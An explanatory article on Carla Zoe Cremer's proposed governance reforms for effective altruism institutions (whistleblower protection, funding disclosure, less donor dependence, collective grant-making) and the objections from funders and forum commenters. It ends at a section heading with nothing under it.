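# Carla Zoe Cremer's proposed governance reforms for effective altruism institutions

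## Cremer's criticism of effective altruism institutions up to December 2021

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In early 2022, the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer gave the movement's leaders and funders a written list of reforms for its institutions, including protection for whistleblowers, disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest, less dependence on a few donors, and collective decisions on grants. Cremer had developed the reasons for these reforms in a 2020 forum post and a December 2021 paper with Luke Kemp. The first public version of the proposals accompanied that paper.

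### The institutions and their money

EA institutions are the charities, funders, research institutes and event organisers that identify with the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the main conference series, EA Global, the movement's online forum and its community health team. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers. Two charities, one in the UK and one in the US, legally housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, and later took the name Effective Ventures. About 30 senior people met each year at an invitation-only Leaders' Forum (now the Coordination Forum), and other members of the movement learned little about their discussions.

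Very few people controlled effective altruism's money. The movement's largest funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The concentration was clear in the study of existential risk, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) added up Open Philanthropy's grants up to 1 December 2021: $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for global catastrophic risks. Both worked at institutes with ties to such donors. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which the technology millionaire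 Jaan Tallinn had co-founded. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, then became a second large funder. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, later wrote in a forum comment of "two major funders in this space" (*All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*).

Cremer was partly inside the effective altruism movement and partly outside it. Her 2020 post drew on five years' experience of the movement, and in December 2021 she still presented herself and Kemp as early-career researchers within the community. Later, writing on the forum as CarlaZoeC, she said that her big mistake was "to not be an EA but to comment on EA". She nevertheless thought that outsiders had standing to comment, and that people who set out to analyse risks on behalf of all humanity owe the rest of humanity an account of who influences funding and why.

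### The 2020 argument against value-alignment

People in the movement often praise a colleague, a donor or an organisation as "value-aligned". In "Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists", Cremer found no concise definition of the term in the central organisations' writing. It could mean supporting EA, sharing a worldview, or working on whatever the movement considered most important. She argued that selecting people for this quality would, over time, weaken the movement's ability to notice its own mistakes.

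Members reasonably want to do the most good per dollar and per hour, and a team whose members already agree works faster because it spends less time arguing about methods. But people who agree on fundamentals also tend to share assumptions, including what Cremer called "mute" assumptions, which the people who hold them do not recognise as assumptions. As a result, nobody on the team finds the alternatives plausible enough to investigate.

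Cremer argues that two features of the movement make this worse: its hierarchy and its regard for intelligence. The leaders of central organisations set priorities, hire staff and choose grant recipients, and they tend to choose people who think as they do. Staff also move between the bodies that give money and the bodies that receive it. Members defer to leaders because they believe the leaders are cleverer and have thought longer about the question. A member puzzled by a leader's decision therefore doesn't know whether the decision is wrong or they have misunderstood it, and risks looking slow by saying so. Small disagreements remain welcome and reassure everybody that criticism works, but deep disagreement harms the person who voices it. People who do not fit in leave or never join, which makes the next round of selection narrower still.

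Cremer said that none of this requires bad actors, and that hierarchy, homogeneity and deference are common in groups and often useful. In her view, they were dangerous in effective altruism because its ambition was so large. A movement that wants to act for all of humanity has to find out what is good for humanity, and Cremer thought effective altruism had settled on answers too early.

Cremer's strongest quantitative evidence came from surveys of moral views. In 2019, 81% of the effective altruists who responded favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right, compared with about 23% of professional philosophers. Only 3% of effective altruists favoured deontology, the ethics of duties, compared with 25% of philosophers. Cremer conceded that effective altruists might be right about ethics. The figures show unusual agreement, but they don't establish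 that hiring or grant-making caused it, since people with consequentialist views may just find the movement attractive. They also don't measure whether errors went uncorrected. On that question, she relied on her own impressions and on members who told her privately that they shared them but feared losing respect or funding. Some of her evidence was thin. To illustrate a culture of fandom, she cited admiring questions that forum users had put to William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the movement, but one reader replied that these were normal and friendly for a public question-and-answer session.

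Cremer proposed modest remedies in 2020. She asked the movement to define value-alignment and study how much of it is useful, since too much variety can also severely impair a group. She also wanted members to treat the movement's goal as not yet found. She did not yet propose reforms involving boards, votes or whistleblowers.

By then Cremer had seen a document in which CEA staff tried to score the quality she was worried about. She made it public only later, in the Vox essay *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), where she wrote that a draft system for scoring people who attended the movement's conferences had circulated at CEA in 2019. The score, called PELTIV for "potential expected long-term instrumental value", included value-alignment and IQ among the traits to assess, awarded points for IQ only above 120, and placed work on AI or at EA organisations above work on global poverty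 or climate change. Cremer described the document as clearly a draft, and the person behind it told her that the measure had been discarded. The document is therefore evidence of what some CEA staff were prepared to consider in 2019, but not that CEA ever picked or ranked its guests this way.

### *Democratising Risk*

The 2021 paper shifted the criticism from the movement's culture to a field of research that the movement largely funded. Cremer and Kemp called the field's dominant framework "techno-utopian", by which they meant a combination of three beliefs: that humans should explore posthuman forms of life, that the right act is the one that maximises total well-being, and that effects on the far future should often override present concerns. People who hold all three will count a permanent halt in technological progress as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction by nuclear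 war, even if humanity then lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years. Cremer and Kemp thought few people alive would agree. They argued that under moral uncertainty it is risky to let one rare outlook determine which dangers researchers study and which remedies they recommend, particularly when the remedies may themselves be dangerous, though they did not conclude that the three beliefs are false. They saw the question of how much risk to accept, and for the sake of what future, as partly political and open to reasonable disagreement. They therefore proposed a wider range of approaches in the field, deliberative democratic procedures for its policy recommendations, and a separation between the study of catastrophe and the ethics of what humanity should become.

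Cremer announced the paper on the EA Forum in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post about the experience of writing it. She reported that the published text was version 28 and that more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them approached because the authors expected them to be sceptical. She said many reviewers in the movement had disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments, but others had accused the authors of poor scholarship and bad intentions. Some, she wrote, had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. She also reported that senior scholars had told the authors privately that any critique of central figures could lose them EA funding, for example from Open Philanthropy.

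The authors did not endorse that fear. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," they wrote. Later in the thread, Cremer said that the scholars' reasons had not convinced her and that her own dealings with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. But she thought the fear could do harm even if it was unfounded, because Open Philanthropy might behave perfectly well while people lower in the hierarchy, with influence over the jobs and grants of junior researchers, acted as though it would not. This seems right, since a chilling effect requires only that people believe in a penalty, and one large funder can produce that belief without doing anything. But her account lacks detail that others could check, because she withheld the names of those involved to protect their privacy.

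It later emerged that Émile P. Torres, by then a fierce public opponent of longtermism (the view that shaping the far future is a moral priority), had worked with Kemp on an early draft. One forum user suggested that this could explain why some readers had taken the paper for a hostile attack. CarlaZoeC replied that she had joined in December 2020 and found that the draft needed major rewriting in tone and content. She said the three then stopped working together because their aims differed, and admitted that the likely reaction to Torres's name was one factor in the split. She also said that the people whose discomfort she had described in the post had not known about the earlier collaboration.

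### How funders and readers answered

MacAskill replied from holiday, having only skimmed the post and paper. He said he was sorry that people had discouraged the authors, and that he was excited to fund or otherwise encourage in-depth "red team" work, which deliberately looks for faults in the movement's ideas or in the practical conclusions people drew from them. He gave an email address and promised to try to consider suggestions by the end of January. Another grant-maker assured the authors that such criticism would not be a black mark against them or their institutions "in any funding decisions that I make". A third commenter agreed, found some of the paper's points valid, and added that whoever had warned the authors about angry funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, said it was also interested in paying for critiques.

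These answers were quick and friendly, and they directly addressed the fear of retaliation. But they were personal assurances from the people who held the money, and anyone who doubted them had no procedure to fall back on. Even with an offer to fund critics, the funders would decide which critics deserved it. In the same thread, an anonymous user claimed that open disagreement would probably end their chances of a job or grant in the movement. That user may have been mistaken, but a few comments from funders had evidently not removed the fear.

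The paper itself met stronger resistance. Hudson, whose remarks the forum collects under *All of Rubi J. Hudson's Comments + Replies*, thought it was badly argued, mainly because it was "biting off too much at once". In Hudson's view, Cremer and Kemp asserted in several places that there was a case against the dominant framework and added a citation or two, without making the case or addressing the obvious replies. Hudson objected that they questioned differential technological development (hastening protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones) without setting out the reasons people give for it, and recommended democracy without discussing how future generations could take part.

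Cremer answered that a critique of a whole framework has to be broad and that readers should treat the paper as something like a research agenda. She said that she and Kemp were only listing questions the framework's supporters had left open, not arguing against it, and that nobody asked the field's best-known texts to rebut every possible objection. Hudson replied that pointing out incorrect assumptions is arguing against something, and that the request had been only for the most obvious counterarguments.

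Hudson's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. Cremer and Kemp call the framework "too morally unrepresentative, methodologically flawed, and risky an approach to rely on", a verdict they need to defend as such. Another reader pointed out that they had attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom a case for extreme surveillance that he made only on the hypothesis that technology would otherwise very probably devastate civilisation. Cremer replied that Bostrom had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and that readers' perceptions matter. That is a fair complaint about Bostrom's presentation, but it does not make the paper's summary accurate. Still, weaknesses of this kind bear much more on the paper's claims about existential risk than on how EA institutions should be run.

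The post ended with a list of reforms. Cremer wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies and make each organisation less reliant on EA money and technology billionaires. She also wanted it to set up whistleblower protection, pay for critical work, allow "bottom-up control over how funding is distributed", and make the leaders' forum and funding decisions transparent. She called on it to produce academically credible work, draw on more academic fields, stop glorifying individual thought-leaders, and stop classifying everything as an information hazard, meaning knowledge too dangerous to spread.

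The funders' first replies did not address these demands. One researcher responded to almost every item, with some sympathy, and mostly asked what the demands meant. The researcher asked who would break up the big funders, and how, since most of them are private foundations. Whistleblower protection normally operates within one organisation, so the researcher asked whether Cremer wanted something that covered the whole movement. Another question was whether Open Philanthropy should pay for work it disagrees with purely to keep debate healthy. Ways of pooling small donors' preferences seemed valuable to the researcher, but not as a replacement for large donors with concentrated expertise. The researcher also doubted that academic credibility was a good goal, given how much poor work passes peer review, and added that some information really is hazardous.

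The demand for more funders got the fullest discussion. Funders should not pay for bad research, but it is hard for them to tell bad research from research whose conclusions they dislike. One participant argued that having several funders, even ones who broadly agreed, would make it much less likely that someone was shut out for upsetting a particular person. The researcher accepted that this would help, and that rejection by several independent funders would be better evidence of poor work than rejection by one. But funders who agree too closely amount to a single funder, and funders who disagree too much will pay for projects that the others consider harmful. On this view, "more diversity in funders" was an aim that could be pursued in many ways, several of them probably bad. The researcher would not take such a long list of sweeping changes seriously without clarification and an argument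 for each item. In February 2022 Cremer gave MacAskill a longer, written list.

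## The 2022 reform list and how leaders received it

After Cremer and Kemp announced their paper, funders offered to pay for criticism of the movement, and Cremer wrote the list in response to them. She said so at the top of the document, *EA Structural Reforms*, and thanked Kemp for his input. She circulated it among funders and hoped to publish a later version.

### Purpose and structure

Cremer wanted EA institutions that were likely to do good in the long term, converge on correct policies, and remain a nice environment for most members. The second aim continued her 2020 argument against value-alignment.

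Cremer sorted the measures by how sure she was of them. She wanted the movement to hire someone full time to work out different ways of implementing those in List A and then put one into practice, so a funder who liked List A could have started by paying one salary. List B contained ideas that she thought deserved research and concrete proposals, and any that held up would move to List A.

Cremer left out most of her reasons and said she would write them down only if she got "a clear signal that this is worth my time". After 28 versions of *Democratising Risk* her reluctance is easy to understand, but it weakened the document. The researcher who had gone through her December catalogue had asked for clarification and for an argument for each item. The new list was clearer in places. For instance, it dropped the call to break up the big funders and added a number and a deadline to the call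 for less reliance on EA money. But it still lacked most of the arguments, so funders had to show interest before they could see the case for any particular measure.

Members returned to this problem in January 2023, in the comments on a forum post by joshcmorrison, *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* (2023). A commenter called Jason thought it unfair to criticize reformers for not giving specifics if they had good reason to expect their proposals to be dismissed out of hand. But Cremer had less reason to expect that in early 2022, because the funders had just responded to her warmly. A short paragraph on each measure would have taken little effort and given them something specific to argue with.

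### List A

The first measure was a whistleblower protection scheme for members of EA organisations. It would give legal, financial and social support to people who wanted to disclose information in the public interest. In practice, that means advice on what they may lawfully disclose, money for fees or lost income, and help for people whose colleagues may also be their friends. Cremer had already reported a fear of losing respect or funding, which the scheme addressed.

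Employment law already gives whistleblowers some protection. Jason pointed out in joshcmorrison's thread that US protection for private employees is quite narrow, and he believed it often restrains only the current employer. It would not stop a funder from blacklisting the whistleblower, or a former manager from disparaging them to the next employer. In a small movement with few funders, those may be the penalties people fear most, so the measure could have added protection that the law did not provide.

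Jan Kulveit, who thought most of Cremer's proposals were bad or would have no effect, objected in the same thread that a formal scheme makes little sense for a team of four, which would often be better served by an outside contact such as CEA's community health team. He also warned that a system which only appears to protect people can be worse than none. CarlaZoeC replied that she had never said every organisation needed its own scheme, and the wording of the list does allow a shared one. A shared scheme would still have to be independent, and the community health team is part of CEA, which a whistleblower might want to report.

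Another commenter, mikko, noted that the list conflated protection, which stops an organisation from punishing people who speak up, with incentives, which give them a reason to do so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays informants 10–30% of the sanctions it collects. mikko thought incentives more promising for the movement because one small central office could run them without adding bureaucracy elsewhere. The office could take over the investigation or help the whistleblower find a new job, which comes close to the financial and social support Cremer had in mind.

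Cremer also proposed that every institution list its funding sources on its website and that grant-makers report their conflicts of interest in detail. The funding lists would let readers of a report on AI risk, for example, see whether its authors' institute depended on a funder with a strong interest in the subject. Most organisations could list their funders in an afternoon, although Cremer did not say whether they should publish amounts or how they should treat anonymous donors.

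Cremer proposed conflict-of-interest reporting to address the close ties between funders and grantees. A grant-maker might share a house with an applicant or have worked with one, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. Reporting alone does not remove the conflict, and Cremer did not say when a grant-maker should withdraw from a decision. She later acknowledged the limits of such rules in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, noting that the energy company Enron had extensive conflict-of-interest reporting but thoroughly evaded it.

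The most demanding financial measure was a target for each EA institution to reduce its reliance on EA funding sources by 50% within five years. Cremer did give a reason for this one, arguing in brackets that an organisation that has to raise money elsewhere must convince non-members that its work is good and relevant enough to pay for.

If an organisation has a budget of £2.0m and gets £1.8m of it from EA funders, halving the EA funding would cut it to £0.9m. The organisation would then have to find £0.9m elsewhere or shrink. But "reliance" could also mean the share of the budget that comes from EA funders, and the two readings lead to different results.

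| Illustrative case | EA money | Other money | Total budget | EA share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £1.8m | £0.2m | £2.0m | 90% |
| Replaces the lost EA money | £0.9m | £1.1m | £2.0m | 45% |
| Shrinks instead | £0.9m | £0.2m | £1.1m | 82% |
| Keeps its EA money and grows | £1.8m | £2.2m | £4.0m | 45% |

Given Cremer's stated reason, the share of an organisation's budget that comes from EA is probably a better measure than the amount. An organisation could halve the amount by shrinking, but it would still get more than four-fifths of its budget from the same funders and would have convinced no outsiders. If it kept all its EA money, it could halve the share by raising another £2.0m elsewhere. The target was also the same for every institution, so a charity that got only 20% of its money from EA would have had to cut that to 10%, although it had evidently already persuaded outsiders.

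joshcmorrison gave a similar reason for outside money in 2023. People in the movement may be bad judges of the value of recruiting more people to it, he argued, and having to appeal to external funders helps to check that bias. He suggested that large funders pay for such work in time-limited bursts, after which the new institutions would have to support themselves from other sources.

The difficulty is finding other sources of money. In the same thread, Lukas Gloor complained that Cremer's document had very little on the costs of reducing centralised funding, and said that nobody can just wish diversified money into existence. Kulveit added that even a movement that recruited donors regardless of their means would get most of its money from the richest few, because wealth is so unequal. The commenter Denkenberger replied that most philanthropy does not come from billionaires. He thought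 CEA could have broadened the donor base somewhat if it had not spent several years neglecting Giving What We Can, which asks ordinary people to pledge part of their income.

Both sides have a point, because some organisations can raise outside money more easily than others. A charity that distributes mosquito nets can appeal to almost any donor, but an institute that studies human extinction has fewer potential funders, and outsiders may turn it down because they have not yet noticed the problem it works on. Its failure to raise outside money is therefore weak evidence of poor work, and a strict deadline could close it. The target makes more sense as something most organisations work towards than as a rule for all of them.

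List A also called for collective decisions on EA grants within five years, starting with small experiments.

Cremer wanted EA Global to stop holding "fireside chats", which are friendly on-stage interviews, with leaders. Well-known members and organisations would instead debate their disagreements or try "double crux", a method in which two people look for the specific point they disagree on that would change either's mind if they turned out to be wrong about it. Lesser-known members would get more time on stage, and outside academics who disagreed with effective altruism would give central talks and debate its leaders. These changes addressed the deference that Cremer had described in 2020, since members who watch two leaders disagree learn that a question is open, which they would not learn from an admiring interview. The changes were also among the easiest on the list to adopt, because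 CEA could have made them when it next planned a programme.

She also asked for more openness about who gets into EA Global, who doesn't, and why. This mattered to her because applicants could not tell whether anyone was judging them by a standard like the one CEA drafted in 2019 for scoring conference guests and then abandoned. Publishing the names of rejected applicants would embarrass them, but CEA could meet most of the concern by publishing its criteria, its acceptance rates and some explanation of borderline decisions. Cremer did not specify in the list which of these she wanted.

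The same item covered the invitation-only Coordination Forum, and again she did not specify what the organisers should disclose. Other members could learn from a list of participants and topics who was discussing the movement's direction. They would learn more from full minutes, but participants might then be less candid.

The last measure was an "online forum of concerns". Once a year, all members of the movement would be invited to raise worries about its central organisations and vote for the most pressing. A central organisation would promise beforehand to address a set number of the top worries, so that it could not choose which to answer after seeing them. The promise was new, because members could already post complaints on the EA Forum but nobody had to answer them. A vote favours widely shared worries, so a serious problem known to only a few employees would probably lose, but Cremer's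 whistleblower scheme was meant to cover such cases.

### List B

Several ideas in List B would have opened institutions to people outside the movement. Cremer proposed giving good journalists full access to investigate EA institutions, employing more non-EAs there, and improving the representation of academic fields with few members in the movement. She also proposed a survey of intellectual diversity, which arguably belonged in List A because it was cheap and would have tested the claim of homogeneity that much of her criticism relied on.

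Other proposals would have made criticism a regular activity. She suggested an EA red team and a programme of debates, lectures, competitions and expert visits on the movement's theory of change (how its actions are supposed to produce the results it wants). She also suggested making that question the theme of an EA Global conference.

Two proposals went much further. One would have taken strategic, funding and hiring decisions away from an institute's director or chief executive. Cremer did not say who should make them instead, whether a board, the staff or the wider membership. The choice matters a great deal because a board can overrule a director without much change to daily work, while a staff vote on every appointment would change it completely.

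The other was a "counter foundation" to carry out critical reporting, investigative journalism and "counter research" on EA and other philanthropic institutions. Independent people would run it on its own donations. It would have a guaranteed minimum budget in proportion to other EA funding, for instance enough for at least one researcher. The guarantee addresses a weakness in the funders' December 2021 offers, which let them choose which critics to pay. But if donations fell short, the funders the foundation was criticising would presumably have to make up the difference. A fixed formula would limit their discretion, provided they could not withdraw from it after an unwelcome investigation.

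Cremer later called the measures "absolutely standard" safeguards against misconduct in large bureaucracies, and said they were not her own ideas. That is a fair description of whistleblower protection and of disclosing funding and conflicts of interest, but the 50% target, the annual vote on worries and the counter-foundation are closer to experiments. Presenting them all together made it easier for sceptics to dismiss the ordinary measures along with the unusual ones.

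### The meeting and the email

In February 2022, Cremer spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for measures that would take arbitrary power out of the hands of a few people. He was an associate professor at Oxford, where she was a student. By her account in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, her suggestions included rewarding disagreement with leaders like MacAskill, conflict-of-interest reporting, less reliance on EA donors, incentives for whistleblowing and democratic control of grants. He told her there was quite a diversity of opinion among the leadership.

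She then sent one more email, to MacAskill and his team at the Forethought Foundation, which promotes academic research on global priorities. CarlaZoeC wrote in January 2023 that the email set out the first steps towards testing decentralised decisions, especially on grants, including data collection, prototypes and research to check some of her own claims. She offered advice and help but said they should hire someone else to lead the project. MacAskill replied that he was busy and would forward the email to his team. She invited further questions and, she wrote, "never heard from anyone again".

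This is Cremer's account, given after FTX had collapsed. She reported that MacAskill had since tweeted that he believed he had been wrong to deprioritise such measures. The tweet fits her description of the outcome, but it doesn't show what he thought of the proposals at the time or whether anyone on his team considered them. Cremer called the idea that he was solely responsible "ridiculous", but thought he could easily have made sure that something happened because he was better placed than others to delegate.

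MacAskill could not have adopted the list by himself, because CEA ran the conferences, each funder had its own rules on conflicts of interest, and each institution controlled its own website. But he did not need to change any of these to accept what the email proposed, which was to hire someone to run a trial. If he had declined and given reasons, Cremer could have responded to them. The funders had publicly invited criticism, but no one was responsible for responding when it came as a proposal for reform.

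### What existed by November 2022

The movement's most visible effort to invite criticism that year was a writing contest. On 1 June, *Announcing a contest* (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022) invited critical work on the theory or practice of effective altruism, with a planned $100,000 in prizes and a deadline of 1 September. The judges received 341 submissions and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. The contest resembled the red-team work that MacAskill had offered to fund in December 2021, before he received Cremer's list. Cremer did not describe the contest as a result of her proposals.

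The top prizes went to two critiques of cost-effectiveness models, mainly that of the charity evaluator GiveWell, a review of a forecast about advanced AI, and a new framework for population ethics. Critical reviews of the work of two powerful institutions, CEA's community building and Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform, won $5,000 each. An essay that argued the movement had failed to disclose conflicts of interest arising from its reliance on Bankman-Fried won no prize, though one judge later singled it out as worth reading.

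In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer wrote that effective altruists had congratulated themselves on the contest and "kept everything that actually could have made a difference just as it was". This understates what the contest achieved. In response to one prize-winning entry, GiveWell agreed that it had overestimated the value of deworming programmes, and said that an earlier correction would have redirected $2–8 million in grants. But Cremer was right that the contest did not change who made decisions. Its panel included several people affiliated with CEA, it ran once, and the organisations criticised did not have to reply.

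One judge, who read 170 entries, reported in *what i learned from the criticism contest* that most people made the same points, some of which dated back to 2011. The judge thought this could mean that the movement ignored its critics, that critics didn't read earlier work, or that there were only a few broad criticisms to make. The judge and others were launching an "EA Bug Tracker" to help tell these explanations apart and keep valid criticisms visible. Cremer's forum of concerns shared a purpose with the tracker, but would also have required an organisation to respond.

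Some whistleblower policies probably existed too. In January 2023, two months after the collapse, Kulveit and another commenter, Eli Nathan, said in joshcmorrison's thread that many EA organisations already had them. They did not name the organisations or say when the policies began, though Kulveit added that some went by other names. Neither traced the policies to Cremer's list, and legal requirements in some countries are a likelier origin. The policies would have matched her scheme only if they also gave legal and financial support to people who took information to the public.

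Cremer said she had been "entirely unsuccessful in inspiring EAs to implement any of my suggestions". The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme, which gave many individuals their own budgets to distribute, came closest to her proposals on grants. She welcomed the programme but did not claim credit for it.

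## The proposal for collective control of grants and the objections to it

Collective grant-making was the most detailed item in *EA Structural Reforms*, where Cremer described how funders could test it before adopting it.

### How it would work

The tests would begin in a "safe cause area". Cremer did not define this, but she presumably meant a field in which a bad grant wastes money without hurting anyone, which would allow mosquito nets and rule out research on dangerous pathogens. A funder would set aside small pots of money for that area and have groups distribute them under different decision rules. Under every rule, participants would first deliberate, collecting and weighing arguments in public, and then vote. Subject-matter experts would always take part, with their views "weighed appropriately". For some decisions, a random sample of EAs would join them, while others would be open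 to any EA, or even to people outside the movement.

At the same time, a random sample of EAs, chosen by lot (sortition), would evaluate the decisions of one existing funding committee, which would continue to make grants. Cremer did not specify whether the evaluators could overturn a grant or only comment on it. This part of the plan was the easiest to try because no donor had to give up control of any money.

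Cremer named majority voting and quadratic voting as possible rules. In a majority vote, a person who cares a great deal about a grant has no more influence than a person who barely cares. Quadratic voting gives each voter a budget of credits, and the credits used on a grant equal the square of the number of votes cast on it. With 100 credits, a voter can cast 10 votes on one grant (10² = 100) or 5 votes on each of four grants (4 × 5² = 100). The first vote on a grant uses 1 credit and the tenth uses 19, so voters can express a strong preference, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. Somebody who controls four accounts with 25 credits each can exploit this by casting 5 votes from each account on the same grant. That gives them 20 votes for 100 credits, while an honest voter would get 10, so the organisers have to know who the voters are.

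### Why a group might judge better

Cremer argued for collective control of grants mainly on the grounds that it would lead to better decisions. In January 2023, writing as CarlaZoeC, she complained that people dismissed decentralised reasoning without engaging with the scholars who had spent years on it, and suggested starting with Hong and Page, and Landemore.

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled people who each use their own method to search for the best solution to a problem and pass it on when they get stuck. They proved that a team drawn at random from a large pool can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places. The proof requires that the problem be too hard for any one person to solve every time, that everyone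 have some competence, and that whenever one person is stuck, somebody else in the pool be able to improve on the answer. Everyone must also agree on which of two answers is better once they see both.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem has very little mathematical content. A large enough random team contains every kind of solver, so by assumption it never stays stuck. The "best" team in the proof consists only of copies of the single best solver, who is assumed to get stuck sometimes. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, and it has little bearing on a real committee of experts who differ from one another. The condition about agreeing on answers is also hard to meet in grant-making. Two people can compare the prices of mosquito nets, but they may never find out which of two grants for research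 on human extinction was better.

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argued more broadly that nobody knows in advance which perspective a political question will require, so the safest way to include it is to involve many people, or a random sample if there are too many to deliberate together. Discussion sorts good arguments from bad ones, and voting then cancels out some of the remaining errors, provided that voters are reasonably competent on average and don't all err in the same direction.

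An identity that Page popularised makes the last condition precise. If several people estimate a quantity and the group uses their average, then:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose a grant would save 80 lives, and each person in two groups of three estimates that number.

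| Estimates | Group average | Squared error of the average | Members' average squared error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 110 | 70 | 100 | 967 | 867 |
| 40, 45, 50 | 45 | 1,225 | 1,242 | 17 |

The first group's average is closer to the truth than any member's guess because some members guess above 80 and others below it. In the second group everyone guesses too low, so averaging removes almost none of the error, and the member who said 50 does better than the group. A random sample of like-minded EAs would resemble the second group. If Cremer was right in 2020 that EAs share assumptions they do not notice, choosing a committee of them by lot would change who decided without correcting many of their mistakes. By her own argument, the most valuable voters are the people "beyond" the movement, whom she included only for some decisions.

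The identity does not prove that diversity always helps. If the person who said 110 had said 200, diversity would have risen to 5,067, but the squared error of the average would also have risen, from 100 to 400. A single specialist who said 75 would have been more accurate than both groups. According to the description of MLST's *X-Risk, Governance, Effective Altruism* (2023), a podcast episode with Cremer and Igor Krawczuk, aggregating diverse thinking in a risk-averse procedure makes it highly probable that a group has converged on the best policy. Neither the identity nor Hong and Page's theorem supports a claim that strong.

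Public deliberation can also reduce the benefit. If members defer to leaders, as Cremer said they did, they may move their estimates towards whatever a well-known person says first. A group could reduce this risk by collecting private estimates before the discussion, but Cremer did not include that step in her proposal.

She took the uncertainty more seriously in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, where she proposed that the movement test decision procedures on itself, since it had local groups worldwide and many independent institutions of different sizes. Student groups could hold online deliberations about global risk and measure how language models affected the debate. Think tanks could run citizens' assemblies on the risks of automation. Open Philanthropy would fund a new research body to collect a decade of results, publish them in anonymised form, and compare group sizes, deliberation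 software and ways of choosing experts. That body could also test distributed grant-giving with its own grants. She accepted that there would be failures and wasted resources. This is a better proposal than the one in the list, which set a five-year deadline for collective funding before anyone had seen the experiments' results.

### Donors' money

The best-known reply is Nick Whitaker's (2023) *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, published on the EA Forum on 18 January. Whitaker criticised both Cremer's list and a longer set of reforms that an anonymous group had just posted. He argued that Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune belongs to them, and that a donor who takes advice from some members of a movement has not promised to hand over the decision. If the two refused to give up control, he wrote, reformers could only try to organise a boycott of Open Philanthropy's money, which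 would mean asking tens or perhaps hundreds of people to risk their livelihoods and would probably leave the movement with less to spend. He added that new donors would stay away from a community that threatened its existing ones.

Whitaker's other main argument was that Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who led Open Philanthropy, chose grants much better than almost any other EA, "let alone a 'lottery selected' group". He thought insularity and conflicts of interest mattered little compared with a deep understanding of the subject.

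The point about ownership is correct, so large donors would have to agree to any such reform. But Cremer had asked funders to run trials, which they were free to do. As a commenter noticed, Whitaker quoted her proposal without the lines about experts, so the amateur panel he criticised was not quite the one she had designed. His claim about competence is plausible, but he offered no comparison of results, and a small trial of the kind Cremer wanted would have provided one.

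A commenter who worked at Lightcone Infrastructure disputed that the money belonged entirely to the donors. Many people had given up lucrative careers to work directly on the movement's problems, trusting others to earn the money, and the commenter thought this gave them a real claim to part of it. Following this reasoning, Lightcone paid its staff 30% less than it thought they could earn in industry. Others answered that nobody had made such a deal, and that people doing direct work could expect only that funders would support it if it was good. The commenter's argument did not support democratic control either, because the commenter wanted control of the money to follow past impact and thought that a few people had produced most of that impact.

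### Who would vote

Moskovitz wrote in the discussion that he had "seriously considered this proposal" and had a selfish reason to like it, because he did not enjoy being responsible for the money. But he could not find a workable way to define the electorate. He had asked Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who had since started a group that favoured sortition. Rosenstein thought it effectively impossible to define an electorate well unless it consisted of the people who live in a place or of the whole world.

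Moskovitz worried that outsiders would join to capture the money. Membership fees seemed to him too weak a protection for such large sums, and he recalled that a hostile takeover of the Sierra Club in San Francisco had almost succeeded in 2015. He also did not see how to write membership criteria without first settling what effective altruists believe, for instance whether they must care about shrimp. He feared that voters would drift towards popular causes that already had plenty of money, such as climate change.

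Several people proposed tests of membership, including years of donating, work at an EA organisation, or karma, the points forum users earn from upvotes. One commenter guessed that someone trying to collect karma could earn 40 to 60 points an hour. If each point controlled $10 of grants, an hour of insincere posting would give that person control of $400 to $600. The anonymous reformers replied that sortition makes infiltration unattractive, since hardly anyone would spend years pretending to be an EA for a small chance of a seat on one panel. This is a good answer for a small panel with a limited budget, but it is less convincing for billions of dollars, because an organised group could enter many people in the draw.

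Moskovitz thought the reformers' criteria made sense but were "pretty far from a democracy", and he reacted similarly to Cremer's weighted experts. He noted that Open Philanthropy's programme officers were already experts who consulted other experts, and that forum users already criticised their decisions in detail in public. The comparison has some force, but the forum users had no vote and the officers could ignore them.

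Berger objected to the democratic ideal itself, writing that the usual case for democracy would favour sharing control much more widely than among the self-selected members of one movement. Another commenter said, for example, that an EA has no better claim to decide how mosquito nets are distributed than the Kenyans who need them. Berger was more persuaded by the argument that extra decision-makers would bring knowledge or efficiency, but he thought it supported more regranting or forecasting tournaments. Cremer's own case rested mostly on knowledge, so they disagreed more about the method than the aim. But they differed over power. A funder chooses its regranters and can drop them, so regranting would leave it with the kind of power Cremer wanted to reduce.

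### Ways around the objections

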